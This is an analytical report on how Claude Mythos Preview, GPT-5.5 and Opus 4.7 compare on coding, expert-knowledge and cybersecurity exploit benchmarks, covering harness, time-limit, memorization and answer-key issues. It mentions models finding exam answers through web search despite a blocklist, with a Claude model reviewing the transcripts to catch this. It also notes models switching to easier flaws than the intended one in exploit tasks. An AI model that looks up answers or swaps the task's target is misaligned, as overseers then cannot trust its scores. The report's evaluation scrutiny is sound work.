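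Time limits cause a large share of failures on this benchmark. In Buchanan and colleagues' runs of version 2.1, more than half of failed attempts had run out of time. The share was 68% with Anthropic's Claude Code and 18% with Google's Gemini CLI. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI reported how often its April runs hit the limit, so it is unclear how many of each model's 16 or so task failures were due to running out of time.

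### Memory and processors

Scores also depend on the computer that runs the container. Anthropic ran one Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0 under six hardware settings, with the same harness and tasks, and reported the results in *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*. The strictest setting gave each container exactly the memory and processing power that the benchmark recommends and shut it down if it went over. The model scored 6 points higher under the most generous setting, which had no upper limit.

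The score improved because fewer attempts crashed and because extra memory let the model solve tasks in ways that had been impossible before. Under the strictest setting, 5.8% of attempts failed because of infrastructure errors, often because a container briefly needed more memory than it was allowed. Raising the limit to three times the recommended amount cut that to 2.1%, but the score hardly changed, since most of the attempts that had crashed would have failed anyway. Above three times, the new solutions became possible, and the score rose by almost 4 points, faster than the errors fell.

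The task `bn-fit-modify` shows how this can favor one model over another. It requires fitting a Bayesian network, a statistical model of how variables depend on each other. Some models start by installing a large collection of Python data-science packages, which works if there is plenty of memory. Under a tight limit, the container runs out of memory during the installation, before the model has written any of its solution. Other models write the mathematics from scratch, which needs much less memory, so they can succeed under either setting.

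For Mythos Preview, Anthropic guaranteed the recommended resources and set the ceiling at three times that amount, within the range where its scores had barely changed. OpenAI did not publish its hardware settings. Anthropic advises skepticism about gaps below 3 points unless testers have documented and matched their settings, so this is another reason to treat GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview as tied. Anthropic also noticed that pass rates seemed to vary with the time of day, probably because busy servers respond more slowly, but it did not measure this.

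### What the 92.1% rerun measured

Some of the tasks were faulty. Terminal-Bench (2026) released version 2.1 on 6 May 2026, which repairs 28 of the 89 tasks. Buchanan and colleagues, who led the repairs, found that 16 of the 28 had instructions that did not match the tests. In one database task, the tests expected Spark SQL while the instructions asked for PostgreSQL, a different dialect of SQL. Twelve tasks depended on something outside the container, such as a software package or website, that had since changed. Eight had unsuitable hardware or time limits. Some tasks had more than one of these faults.

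The repairs greatly changed the success rates on a few tasks. In `polyglot-c-py`, the rate rose from 5% to 80% after the maintainers corrected the tests. Other tasks became harder. A broken setup in `overfull-hbox` had let wrong answers pass, and the task's success rate fell from 53% to 37% once the tests could detect them.

These faults may have made the strongest models' scores more similar on version 2.0. On 13 of the 28 faulty tasks, at most 15% of attempts succeeded. A model that failed all 13 and solved every other task would have scored 85.4%, about 3 points above GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview. A strong model could score higher by solving some of the 13, but their difficulty left little room for either model to outscore the other.

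Anthropic ran its second test in April, before version 2.1 was finished, using the repairs that were already public. It also raised the time limit to four hours, roughly four times the usual limit. Mythos Preview's score rose from 82.0% to 92.1%, or from about 73 tasks to 82. Only 76 tasks are outside the group of 13, so the model must have solved the equivalent of at least six of the 13.

Anthropic changed the tasks and the time limit together, so the 10-point gain could have come from either. Results for other models suggest that the repairs alone often did little. With Terminus-2, Claude Opus 4.6 rose by only 0.9 points between versions 2.0 and 2.1 at the normal limits, but with Claude Code it rose by 12.1 points. Most of the repaired tasks were hard, so a model as strong as Mythos Preview may have gained more from the repairs than Opus 4.6 did.

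Mythos Preview's 92.1% can't be compared directly with GPT-5.5's 82.7%, because GPT-5.5 had neither the repaired tasks nor the extra time. Under the same changes, GPT-5.4 gained 7 points in Anthropic's tests. If GPT-5.5 had gained as much, it would have scored about 90%, only two tasks behind Mythos Preview, and the test conditions would explain most of the 9-point gap. This is a guess, since the benefit of extra time varies from model to model.

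### Conflicting scores for GPT-5.4

Another problem is that when Anthropic ran GPT-5.4 in OpenAI's own Codex harness, the model scored much lower on the ordinary test than OpenAI had reported.

| GPT-5.4 with Codex, tested by | Conditions | Score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Version 2.0 | 75.1 |
| Anthropic | Version 2.0, normal limits | 68.3 |
| Anthropic | Early 2.1 repairs, four-hour limits | 75.3 |
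| Terminal-Bench team | Version 2.0, normal limits | 76.0 |
| Terminal-Bench team | Version 2.1, normal limits | 77.3 |

Anthropic's score for GPT-5.4 on the standard test is 6.8 points below OpenAI's, a difference of about six tasks. In Anthropic's setup, GPT-5.4 reached OpenAI's published score only with repaired tasks and four-hour time limits. The Terminal-Bench team's results are close to OpenAI's, so OpenAI does not seem to have inflated its figure. Something in Anthropic's setup probably lowered GPT-5.4's score. Possible causes include a lower effort setting, slower responses from OpenAI's servers, and differences in the containers.

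Chance is a less likely explanation if both companies averaged five runs. The same model was run on the same tasks, so only the variation between attempts matters. Judging by the leaderboard margins, two such averages should usually agree within about 3.5 points. Single runs would be less reliable. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus found in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* that scores on SWE-bench Verified differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run they picked, even though that benchmark has more than five times as many tasks as Terminal-Bench.

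Anthropic had similar trouble with Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. It left that model out of the rerun because it could no longer reproduce the model's best earlier results, including those Anthropic itself got in February. Changes in outside software had broken several of the tasks and could be part of the reason, but Anthropic does not identify a cause.

Mythos Preview's lead over GPT-5.4 on version 2.0 also depends on whose GPT-5.4 score is used, at 6.9 points with OpenAI's figure and 13.7 with Anthropic's. Testing every model on one company's machines can put a rival's model at a disadvantage if the setup does not suit it, even though this sounds fairer than combining published scores.

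### Has anyone tested them under the same conditions?

No one has published results for Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 on the same version of Terminal-Bench with the same harness and limits. The official Terminal-Bench 2.1 leaderboard, for which a member of the benchmark's team runs the tests, has no entry for Mythos Preview. Anthropic also left that score blank in the comparison table of its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 card, though it included the model in most other rows.

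The leaderboard does list the two publicly sold models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, each run with its own company's harness and with Terminus-2. The margins come from the leaderboard.

| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (score in %) | Own company's harness | Terminus-2 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 83.4 ± 2.2 (Codex) | 78.2 ± 2.4 |
| Opus 4.7 | 69.7 ± 2.7 (Claude Code) | 66.1 ± 2.7 |

GPT-5.5 led Opus 4.7 by 13.7 points in the first comparison and 12.1 in the second, close to the 13.3 points in OpenAI's launch table. Its lead therefore doesn't depend on Codex, or on OpenAI having run the test itself. Two further runs of GPT-5.5 with mini-SWE-agent scored 81% and 83%. Anthropic did the second run on its own machines, and this time its result was close to those of outside testers and even to the Codex score.

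The closest thing to a fair comparison is between the two models' scores with Terminus-2. Mythos Preview scored 82.0% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, and GPT-5.5 scored 78.2% on Terminal-Bench 2.1. Mythos Preview's lead of 3.8 points, or between three and four tasks, is uncertain because the tasks, effort settings and machines differed. But it fits with the idea that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview in April partly because Codex suited GPT-5.5 better than Terminus-2 suited Mythos Preview.

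### Should speed count?

There is a good case for keeping the time limits. Someone waiting for a server to be repaired cares how long the repair takes, and a model that needs four hours for a one-hour job is less useful even if it eventually succeeds. On this view, 82.7% and 82.0% are the scores that matter, and the two models were about equally useful for command-line work in April.

Task writers set Terminal-Bench's time limits according to the resources they had used themselves, not how long any particular user would wait. Some limits were so tight that even the known correct solution could not finish reliably. A model's speed also depends on its hardware and on server load, which can change while the model stays the same. Anthropic raised this concern about slow endpoints again in the Opus 4.8 card.

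Models can still score differently when given longer limits. When Buchanan and colleagues allowed up to 32 times the normal time, most models ran out of time on few attempts, but the smaller open models leveled off at lower scores than GPT-5.4. The remaining unsolved tasks were mostly ones the models could not do in the setups tested. A generous limit can therefore separate models by what they are able to do, which is closer to what most readers want from a benchmark score.

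The longer time limit seems more relevant for Mythos Preview. Anthropic's partners were using it to look for security flaws in important software, where finding a flaw usually matters more than saving a few hours. The ordinary limits are a better guide, though still a rough one, for a programmer who is waiting for the result.

Terminal-Bench's developers have since moved toward generous time and hardware limits. For Terminal-Bench 4.0, they ran the tasks with plenty of time, memory and processing power, then chose limits that would not affect the final scores. They based this method on Anthropic's hardware experiment.

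## What does the gap on Humanity's Last Exam show?

Without tools, a score on Humanity's Last Exam depends much more on the model's knowledge and reasoning than on the harness. Mythos Preview answered 56.8% of the 2,500 questions correctly without tools, about 10 points more than Opus 4.7 and 15 more than GPT-5.5. Web search and other tools raised every model's score but did not close the gap. The lead is too large to be chance and probably reflects real differences in knowledge and reasoning. But Anthropic saw a possible sign that Mythos Preview had memorized some answers, and auditors have found that many of the official answers are wrong.

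### How experts wrote and filtered the questions

The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI released the exam in January 2025, when leading models already scored above 90% on popular older tests. Phan, Gatti and colleagues collected the questions from specialists around the world, who competed for $500,000 in prizes (*Humanity's Last Exam*, 2025). *Nature* published a peer-reviewed version in 2026, titled *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*.

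One of the published questions is how many paired tendons are supported by the small oval bone on each side of a hummingbird's tail. The answer is a single number, so it is easy to grade, but few people outside bird anatomy would know it. Other questions need long reasoning more than rare facts, especially in mathematics, the largest subject. According to Artificial Analysis, 2,158 of the 2,500 questions are text only.

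Contributors had to show that their questions were too hard for the AI models of the time. Scale AI lists GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and o1 among the models it used to test the questions. A question with a free-form answer passed only if every model got it wrong. A multiple-choice question could still pass if one model got it right, since that model might have guessed. Contributors made about 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions passed. Human experts then reviewed those, and the organizers chose the final set. The filter made low scores almost certain at first, and the leading models of early 2025 answered fewer than 10% of the questions correctly.

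The organizers later removed questions that were too easy to look up. Scale AI used AI search tools to find candidates for removal, had people check each one, and replaced some of the deleted questions with others from a backup pool. The organizers also kept a separate set of questions private to detect models that do well only on the public ones.

A second AI model compares each response with the official answer, because the same answer can be written in several ways, such as "1/2" and "0.5". Phan and colleagues used OpenAI's o3-mini for this, while Anthropic used Claude Opus 4.6 to grade Mythos Preview. Anthropic found that an older Claude grader lowered scores on two other benchmarks by sometimes producing badly formatted verdicts. But answers on Humanity's Last Exam are short and leave little room for judgment, so a different grader is unlikely to explain a gap of 10 points.

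### What the models gained from tools

| Model | No tools (%) | With tools (%) | Gain (points) | Gain as a share of questions missed without tools (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 56.8 | 64.7 | 7.9 | 18 |
| Opus 4.7 | 46.9 | 54.7 | 7.8 | 15 |
| GPT-5.5 | 41.4 | 52.2 | 10.8 | 18 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 43.1 | 57.2 | 14.1 | 25 |

Without tools, Mythos Preview answered about 1,420 questions correctly, compared with 1,173 for Opus 4.7 and 1,035 for GPT-5.5. Each score has a standard error of about 1 point. Mythos Preview leads Opus 4.7 by about seven standard errors and GPT-5.5 by about eleven, even by the cautious method of treating the models as if they had taken separate exams. With tools, the order of the other models is less certain. Opus 4.7 leads GPT-5.5 by only 2.5 points, which could be chance, and trails GPT-5.5 Pro by the same amount.

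Mythos Preview scored higher without tools than Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 did with them, and about the same as GPT-5.5 Pro with them. This may be because Mythos Preview already holds much of the knowledge that the other models have to look up. The two OpenAI models gained more from tools, which fits this explanation because it suggests that more of what they lacked was available online.

However, a model that already answers most questions correctly has fewer left to gain. The last column of the table therefore divides each gain by the share of questions the model missed without tools. By that measure, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 benefited equally, and only GPT-5.5 Pro stands out.

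Tools such as web search did not narrow the gap between Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7, which was 9.9 points without tools and 10.0 with them. If Opus 4.7 had trailed only because it lacked facts that are easy to find online, search should have brought it closer. By contrast, Opus 4.7's lead over its predecessor, Opus 4.6, was 6.9 points without tools but only 1.6 with them, which suggests that many of its new correct answers were ones Opus 4.6 could already reach by searching or calculating. Mythos Preview's advantage over Opus 4.7 seems to include something that tools do not supply, perhaps better reasoning or knowledge that is hard to find online. Mythos Preview may also be better at searching.

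With tools, GPT-5.5's gap to Mythos Preview narrowed from 15.4 points to 12.5, and GPT-5.5 Pro's narrowed from 13.7 to 7.5. The two companies used different tools, so this is weak evidence that the OpenAI models reason nearly as well and mainly lack knowledge. A better search engine, or permission to search for longer, would increase the gain regardless of what the model already knew. OpenAI does not describe its search tools or limits for this exam in the GPT-5.5 announcement. Tools also usually include code execution, which helps with calculations and has little to do with looking things up.

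### How Anthropic kept answers out of the search results

Anthropic gave Mythos Preview a search engine, a tool for opening web pages, and the ability to run code. It also used context compaction, which condensed the model's work every 50,000 tokens so that it could continue without keeping the full record in its context. The limit was 3 million tokens per question, enough for up to 60 such stretches.

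A model with web access might find a public exam's official answers instead of working them out. Anthropic blocked sites known to discuss the exam, both in the search engine and in the tool that opens pages. Claude Opus 4.6 then reviewed the record of every run and flagged those in which the model appeared to have found answers in sources about the exam. Anthropic marked confirmed cases as wrong, even though the model might have solved some of those questions by itself.

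These precautions probably caught the obvious cases. They could still miss an answer on an unlisted site if the reviewing model also failed to recognize it. Anthropic did not report how many runs it regraded, so it is hard to judge how often models found answers online. A blocklist also cannot stop a model from using answers it saw during training.

### Did Mythos Preview remember some of the answers?

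In a note to its launch post, Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview still did well on the exam at low reasoning effort, and said this could indicate some memorization.

Effort matters because giving a memorized answer takes far less text than deriving one. If a mathematics question normally requires several pages of work and a model gives the correct number after two lines, it has either found a shortcut or memorized the answer. If it had memorized the answers to many such questions, cutting its reasoning would hardly lower its score. The questions and answers had been public for more than a year by April 2026, so they could have been in all three models' training data. OpenAI put its memorization warning on SWE-bench Pro but not on this exam.

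There are also innocent explanations. A model trained on a paper about hummingbird anatomy can answer the tail-bone question at once, and thinking longer helps little without that knowledge. The exam is supposed to measure this kind of specialist knowledge, even though the model is recalling it from training. A stronger model may also need fewer written steps to solve the same problem, and it may still reason at low effort.

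Anthropic did not publish the low-effort score, so outsiders cannot tell how strong the sign of memorization was. It gave more detail about BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information online. With reasoning and tools turned off, Mythos Preview answered 24.0% of those questions correctly. Some of the responses contained long chains of deduction, which suggests the model was working the answers out. When Anthropic counted only correct answers in transcripts of up to 5,000 tokens, the figure fell to 15.1%, which it considers a better upper limit on memorization. The same method would be less useful on Humanity's Last Exam, because an expert would also answer many of the factual questions immediately.

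Memorization would have to be extensive to explain the whole lead. Mythos Preview answered about 248 more questions correctly than Opus 4.7 and 385 more than GPT-5.5. To account for either lead, it would need to have memorized at least that many answers that it could not have worked out and the other model had not also memorized. That is 17% of its correct answers for the lead over Opus 4.7 and 27% for the lead over GPT-5.5. This is possible for a public exam, but nothing Anthropic published shows memorization on that scale.

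Anthropic could test this more directly by recalculating the scores without the questions it suspects the models memorized, as it did for its coding results. It published no such comparison for this exam. It could also alter some questions so that their answers change, as it did with the charts in CharXiv Reasoning. The organizers' private questions would also be a good test if they are as difficult as the public ones.

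### Wrong answers in the answer key

In 2025 FutureHouse, an organization that builds AI systems for searching scientific literature, audited the exam's text-only chemistry and biology questions. Using human review and AI analysis, it estimated that 29% (±3.7 points) of the official answers directly conflict with published research. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that the exam's reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to check its accuracy fully. The organizers then had experts recheck questions in biology, chemistry and health, and estimated an error rate of 18%, or 25% when they counted disagreements in a way closer to FutureHouse's.

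The method of selecting questions may have made the problem worse. When the official answer to a question is wrong, a model that answers correctly gets marked wrong, so the question looks difficult and passes the filter. If only 4% of the 70,000 attempts had wrong official answers and all of them passed, they would make up 2,800 of the 13,000 questions sent to reviewers, or more than a fifth.

In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) at the Chinese technology company Alibaba audited the whole exam. Outside experts judged each question, its answer and its explanation. Several AI models also tried each question eight times, which helped identify suspicious answers. When a question seemed repairable, two groups of experts independently proposed corrections, and Alibaba's own experts made the final decision. The team accepted 668 questions unchanged, revised 1,143, and could not settle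 the remaining 689.

One of the mistakes concerned speculative decoding, a way of speeding up a language model. A draft model proposes each token, and the main model accepts it with probability

min(1, *P*(main) / *P*(draft))

where *P* is the probability that each model gives to the token. The question asked for the acceptance rate when the same model plays both roles. The two probabilities are then equal, so the rate is exactly 1. The official answer was "less than 1", because the question's author had included tiny rounding differences between computer chips' calculations. A model that understood the method would have lost the point.

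Many of the 1,143 revisions corrected only the explanation, which graders ignore, so they don't mean that 46% of the official answers were wrong. The team's test results allow a better estimate. GPT-5.2 gained 38.04 points on the questions whose wording or answer had changed, and 9.95 points on the whole text-only exam. If its score on the other questions stayed the same, the changed questions make up 9.95/38.04, or about 26%, of the exam. The results for four other models also give 26%, and those for two more give 24% and 29%. This share still includes some questions that needed only a repair to their notation.

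### Could the errors change the ranking?

The corrections raised the scores of all seven models in the published table without reversing the order of any two, but they changed some of the gaps. Opus 4.6's lead over GPT-5.2 fell from 5.6 points to 3.5. The largest change in the gap between any two models was 3.7 points, so correcting errors of this kind could noticeably narrow Opus 4.7's 5.5-point lead over GPT-5.5 but would probably leave Mythos Preview well ahead of both. One weakness of the audit is that the team used AI models to help find errors, so it may have been more likely to correct questions where the models were right than ones where they were wrong.

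Wrong official answers could distort the ranking more seriously if one model had memorized them. Before the corrections, the seven models matched the official answer on only 8% to 20% of the questions that the team later changed. If 26% of the exam has such faults, they could explain Mythos Preview's whole 9.9-point lead over Opus 4.7 only if its match rate on the faulty questions were 38 percentage points higher. If Opus 4.7 matched 20%, as Opus 4.6 did, Mythos Preview would have to match 58%, which seems unlikely without heavy memorization. Such memorization would be easy to detect, because a model that reasons correctly is unlikely to arrive at the same wrong answer as the person who wrote the question. But Anthropic published only total scores, so nobody outside the company can check.

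If the errors instead cost every model about the same number of points, the overall gap is smaller than the gap on the questions without errors. In the extreme case where no model gets credit on the faulty 26%, Mythos Preview's 9.9-point lead over Opus 4.7 becomes a lead of about 13 points on the other 74%.

The effect of the faulty questions on the highest possible score is clearer. A model that answered every sound question correctly and matched the official answer on a fifth of the faulty ones would score about 79%. Mythos Preview scored well below that in April, with 64.7% using tools. Claude Fable 5.2 came much closer in November, with 74.2%.

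In 2026 the exam's makers released HLE-Diamond, a refined version with 1,000 questions, half testing knowledge and half reasoning. In October, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced the original exam with HLE-Diamond in its overall index of model ability. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68% on HLE-Diamond, so better models can still show an improvement. Because HLE-Diamond has fewer questions than the original, its standard error is larger, at about 1.5 points for that score. Separate scores for the two halves could show whether a lead like Mythos Preview's comes from knowing more or from reasoning better, which the total score on the original exam cannot.

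### Why GPQA Diamond shows no gap

GPQA Diamond also tests advanced science, with questions that specialists usually answer correctly and most other people get wrong. But all three models scored about 94% on it, and their highest and lowest scores differed by less than two questions.

This near tie is consistent with the large gaps on Humanity's Last Exam. Opus 4.7 missed only about 11 of the GPQA questions, so a perfect model could have beaten it by at most 5.8 points. It missed more than 1,300 questions on Humanity's Last Exam without tools, so a better model could lead by much more. Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped GPQA Diamond from its index in September because the test was saturated.

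## Was Mythos Preview far ahead in cybersecurity?

Mythos Preview was far ahead of Opus 4.7, but its lead over GPT-5.5 depended on the task. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 nearly tied on CyberGym, the only cybersecurity benchmark with launch scores for all three models. However, CyberGym measures whether a model can trigger known flaws, and Anthropic's main worry was that Mythos Preview could find new flaws and turn them into working attacks. Mythos Preview beat GPT-5.5 on two benchmarks, released in May 2026, that test how well models build attacks. Its margin was modest when the target software's usual protections were off and wide when they were on.

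### A near tie on CyberGym

CyberGym's 1,507 tasks come from flaws that developers have already found and fixed in open-source software. The model receives a general description of the flaw and has to write an input that crashes the old version of the program. If the program reads image files, the input might be a malformed image. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence by the research organization Epoch AI, explains that the input must crash the old version but not the repaired one, so that the crash can be tied to the right flaw.

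With one attempt per task, Mythos Preview scored 83.1%, GPT-5.5 81.8% and Opus 4.7 73.1%. Mythos Preview therefore triggered about 20 more flaws than GPT-5.5 and 151 more than Opus 4.7. The standard error of the difference between the top two scores is about 1.4 points, so their 1.3-point gap could easily be due to chance. Mythos Preview's 10-point lead over Opus 4.7 is more than six standard errors.

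The companies also used different settings. Anthropic ran Mythos Preview at default effort with its usual thinking mode off, although the model could call a "think" tool between steps. OpenAI ran GPT-5.5 at xhigh effort. Matching the settings could change either score by more than the gap between them.

Both leading scores are close to the highest possible on CyberGym. Epoch AI found that about 5% of the descriptions are too vague to identify the flaw, and suspects that the practical limit on scores is lower still. The prompt also doesn't make clear that only the described flaw counts. When Anthropic counted crashes of any kind, frontier models produced a crash in more than 95% of tasks. Many of the remaining failures are therefore crashes caused by a different flaw, which are little evidence of weak hacking ability.

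### A changed score for Opus 4.6

Anthropic first compared Mythos Preview with Opus 4.6 on CyberGym, but the Opus 4.6 score later changed. The Mythos Preview system card lists it as 0.67, and the reference page *CyberGym Benchmark* attributes a more exact figure, 66.6%, to Project Glasswing. Nine days later, at the launch of Opus 4.7, Anthropic reportedly put Opus 4.6 at 73.8%. Epoch AI uses 74%, following a note in the Opus 4.7 system card.

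The increase is about 108 tasks, more than four standard errors, so chance can't explain it. The model was the same, so the cause was presumably a change in how Anthropic ran or graded the test, such as a different harness, prompt or limit.

Anthropic does not seem to have rerun Mythos Preview on CyberGym. Its May card for Opus 4.8 still lists Mythos Preview's score as 83.1%, with no mention of a new run. Anthropic notes there that Mythos Preview's results on a different test, about the Firefox browser, come from a more recent run than the April ones. It would probably have added a similar note for CyberGym if it had rerun that test.

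The revision cut Mythos Preview's lead over Opus 4.6 from 16.5 points to 9.3. If Mythos Preview's score comes from the old setup, 9.3 points may understate its lead. The new setup removed about 22% of Opus 4.6's failures. If it removed the same share of Mythos Preview's failures, the model would score about 87%, 5 points above GPT-5.5. This is a rough guess, but the near tie with GPT-5.5 could partly reflect Anthropic's older setup.

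With the revised figure, Opus 4.7 scored 0.7 points lower than its predecessor on CyberGym, although it gained 10.9 points on SWE-bench Pro. The CyberGym difference is small enough to be chance, but the lack of improvement may have been deliberate, since Anthropic tried to reduce the model's cyber ability during training. The launch announcement doesn't describe the methods or how well they worked.

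### Did GPT-5.5 undercut the case for restricting Mythos Preview?

Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from general release because of its cyber abilities. Sixteen days later, OpenAI publicly released GPT-5.5, which nearly matched it on CyberGym. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) then found that the two models performed similarly in its own tests. In *OpenAI’s GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) highlighted this finding and pointed out that GPT-5.5 was generally available. He also linked to an analysis of a smaller, cheaper model that performed just as well but needed more help from the user.

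The comparison in Schneier's short post weakens the case for restriction, since withholding a model achieves little if the public can buy an equally capable one. The post does not argue, however, that Anthropic should have released its model. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported that the head start Anthropic had promised defenders was shrinking faster than expected. Anthropic had estimated that other companies would need six to 18 months to release a model with similar cyber abilities.

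In the GPT-5.5 announcement, OpenAI defended its broad release. It argued that cybersecurity abilities will spread widely anyway, so it is best to get them to as many defenders as possible.

In May, Anthropic's researchers responded in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026). They wrote that they had worried more about Mythos Preview's ability to exploit flaws than its ability to find them. It could turn flaws into exploits, which are attacks that make a program do what the attacker wants, and combine several steps into a complete attack. An input that triggers a flaw proves that the flaw is real and reachable, but not that an attacker could do harm with it. By this argument, a tie on CyberGym is weak evidence about the ability that led to the restriction.

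Outside researchers Lee and Brumley (2026) make the same distinction in *ExploitBench*, criticizing earlier security benchmarks for treating a crash as a successful attack. They argue that the hard part begins after the crash, when the attacker has to gain control of the program one step at a time.

Anthropic itself cited CyberGym in the Project Glasswing announcement to "reinforce the substantial difference" between Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6. The benchmark stopped being good evidence that Mythos Preview was exceptional once a competitor had nearly the same score. But Anthropic had made the argument about exploits before GPT-5.5 came out. In the Mythos Preview system card, Anthropic described the model as a "step-change in vulnerability discovery and exploitation" and said it preferred real-world tasks to fixed benchmarks. Cheng and colleagues add that no public benchmark of exploit development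 was hard enough for the model at the time.

In July, Anthropic listed five tests of cyber capability in its system card for Claude Opus 5, and CyberGym was no longer among them.

### Turning a known flaw into an attack

In April, Anthropic's main numerical evidence about exploits was its Firefox 147 evaluation. The model starts from 50 categories of crashes in that version of the browser, caused by flaws that Mozilla has since repaired. To succeed, it must run code that a web page should not be able to run and use it to copy a secret file. The test runs Firefox's JavaScript engine in a container and leaves out some of the browser's defenses, including the sandbox, which limits the damage from a successful attack. The model gets five attempts at each category, for a total of 250 trials. An attempt earns full credit for a working exploit and half credit for partial control of the program.

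According to figures Anthropic published in May, Mythos Preview produced a working exploit in 70.8% of trials (177 successes) and Opus 4.7 in 1.2% (three successes). If partial control also counts as success, the rates were 86.8% and 35.2%. The published results cover only Claude models, so they can't be used to compare Mythos Preview with GPT-5.5.

The Firefox test shows how different the two skills are. Opus 4.6 had found all of the crashes but exploited the flaws only twice in several hundred attempts. Opus 4.7 was 10 points behind Mythos Preview at triggering known flaws on CyberGym and nearly 70 points behind at exploiting them in Firefox.

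In the 250 trials, almost every successful Mythos Preview run used the same two flaws, whichever category it started from. Choosing a promising flaw is part of the task, so this was good judgment, but the 70.8% mostly reflects success with two flaws. When Anthropic removed both and repeated the test, Mythos Preview still outperformed the older models. Across the two versions of the test, it exploited four different flaws, compared with one for Opus 4.6.

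ExploitBench is a wider comparison that includes GPT-5.5. Lee and Brumley chose 41 known flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in Google Chrome. They give the model the flawed code and the fix, which show where the flaw is, and leave all of V8's normal protections on. Automatic checks measure how far the model gets through 16 capabilities, from reaching the flawed code to running arbitrary code. Each attempt is limited to 300 turns (one round of thinking and one action each), so slow servers don't lower a model's score as they can on Terminal-Bench.

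Mythos Preview reached the top of the scale, running its own code, on 18 of the 41 flaws. GPT-5.5 did so on one, and only with OpenAI's own harness. Combining two versions of the test raised Mythos Preview's total to 21, and GPT-5.5's total on the public leaderboard was two. No other model on sale got that far on any flaw, although most could reach the flawed code and cause crashes. Lee and Brumley conclude that the most advanced models were just becoming able to build exploits against well-protected software.

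The gap in average scores is smaller but still large. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5 can develop real browser exploits* reports that, with reminders to keep working or finish in time, Mythos Preview achieved an average of 9.90 of the 16 capabilities, GPT-5.5 achieved 5.51 and Opus 4.7 achieved 3.66. Without the reminders, the averages were 9.55, 4.30 and 3.46. These averages cover only flaws in V8, so they are good evidence about attacks on V8 and weaker evidence about attacks on other software.

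### A smaller lead on ExploitGym

A third benchmark, *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026), covers more kinds of software, with 898 known flaws in ordinary programs, V8 and the Linux kernel (the core of the operating system). University researchers designed it, with feedback from coauthors at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The model starts roughly where a successful CyberGym attempt ends, with an input that triggers the flaw, and has two hours to turn it into an attack. To prove success, it must retrieve a secret that it could get only by running unauthorized code. An AI judge then checks that the attack used the intended flaw.

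The main test switches off standard protections, and Wang and colleagues repeated the successful tasks with the protections on.

| ExploitGym successes | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary programs (520 tasks) | 107 | 71 | 4 |
| V8 (185 tasks) | 38 | 27 | 3 |
| Linux kernel (193 tasks) | 12 | 22 | 0 |
| All 898 tasks | 157 | 120 | 7 |
| Repeated with protections on | 45 | 21 | 0 |
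| Any flaw accepted, protections off | 226 | 210 | 9 |

Mythos Preview solved 37 more tasks than GPT-5.5. The two models solved 91 of the same tasks, Mythos Preview solved 66 that GPT-5.5 did not, and GPT-5.5 solved 29 that Mythos Preview did not. These counts allow the more exact formula for two models that took the same test, which gives a standard error of about 10 tasks for the gap. The lead is nearly four standard errors, which is too large to be chance, but it is much smaller than either model's lead over Opus 4.7.

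Mythos Preview's lead also depends on which successes are counted. GPT-5.5 solved almost twice as many kernel tasks, which Wang and colleagues consider an especially important sign of advanced ability. If any route to running unauthorized code counts, Mythos Preview led by only 16 tasks, less than one standard error by the simple formula. Both models often switched from the intended flaw to an easier one nearby. Either flaw would serve an attacker, but the stricter count, which requires the intended flaw, is more useful to a defender who wants to know how dangerous a particular flaw is.

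With protections on, Mythos Preview succeeded on more than twice as many tasks as GPT-5.5. In V8 it succeeded on 17 tasks to GPT-5.5's 3, compared with 38 to 27 when protections were off. This helps explain why Mythos Preview's lead was so much larger on ExploitBench, which always leaves V8's protections on. It also suggests that Mythos Preview's main advantage was in getting past defenses, at least in browsers, though GPT-5.5 stayed ahead in the kernel, by 8 to 3.

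Some of the test conditions may have helped Mythos Preview. Wang and colleagues report that it received an extra file of instructions, although Cheng and colleagues describe the prompts as identical. Anthropic ran the Mythos Preview trials, and only a judge based on Opus 4.6 checked whether its attacks used the right flaw. Human experts also reviewed 58 attempts and rejected 28. The judge wrongly accepted two of those 28 (about 7%), both attacks on the wrong flaw, and made no other mistakes. At that rate, around five of Mythos Preview's 157 successes would be false, too few to remove its lead.

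The two-hour limit probably put Mythos Preview at a disadvantage. It averaged 289 model calls in 102 minutes per task, while GPT-5.5 averaged 375 in 70 minutes. When Wang and colleagues raised the limit to six hours, Mythos Preview kept finding new exploits long after the two-hour mark. They did not test GPT-5.5 with the longer limit, and its score might have risen too.

No model could have solved all 898 tasks, because some of the flaws can't lead to code execution. Epoch AI reports that the benchmark's creators estimate 60% to 70% of them can. If the true figure is the midpoint, 65%, Mythos Preview exploited about 27% of those flaws and GPT-5.5 about 21%.

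### Had Anthropic made Opus 4.7 worse at hacking?

Opus 4.7 solved seven ExploitGym tasks, compared with 15 for Opus 4.6. It often stopped early after concluding that a flaw was impossible to exploit. Its average attempt lasted 14 minutes and cost $3.40, compared with 67 minutes and $21.76 for Opus 4.6. These results fit with Anthropic's attempt to reduce the model's cyber ability, which may have reduced its persistence more than its skill. But Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro often stopped early for the same reason, and nothing suggests that Google had tried to reduce its cyber ability.

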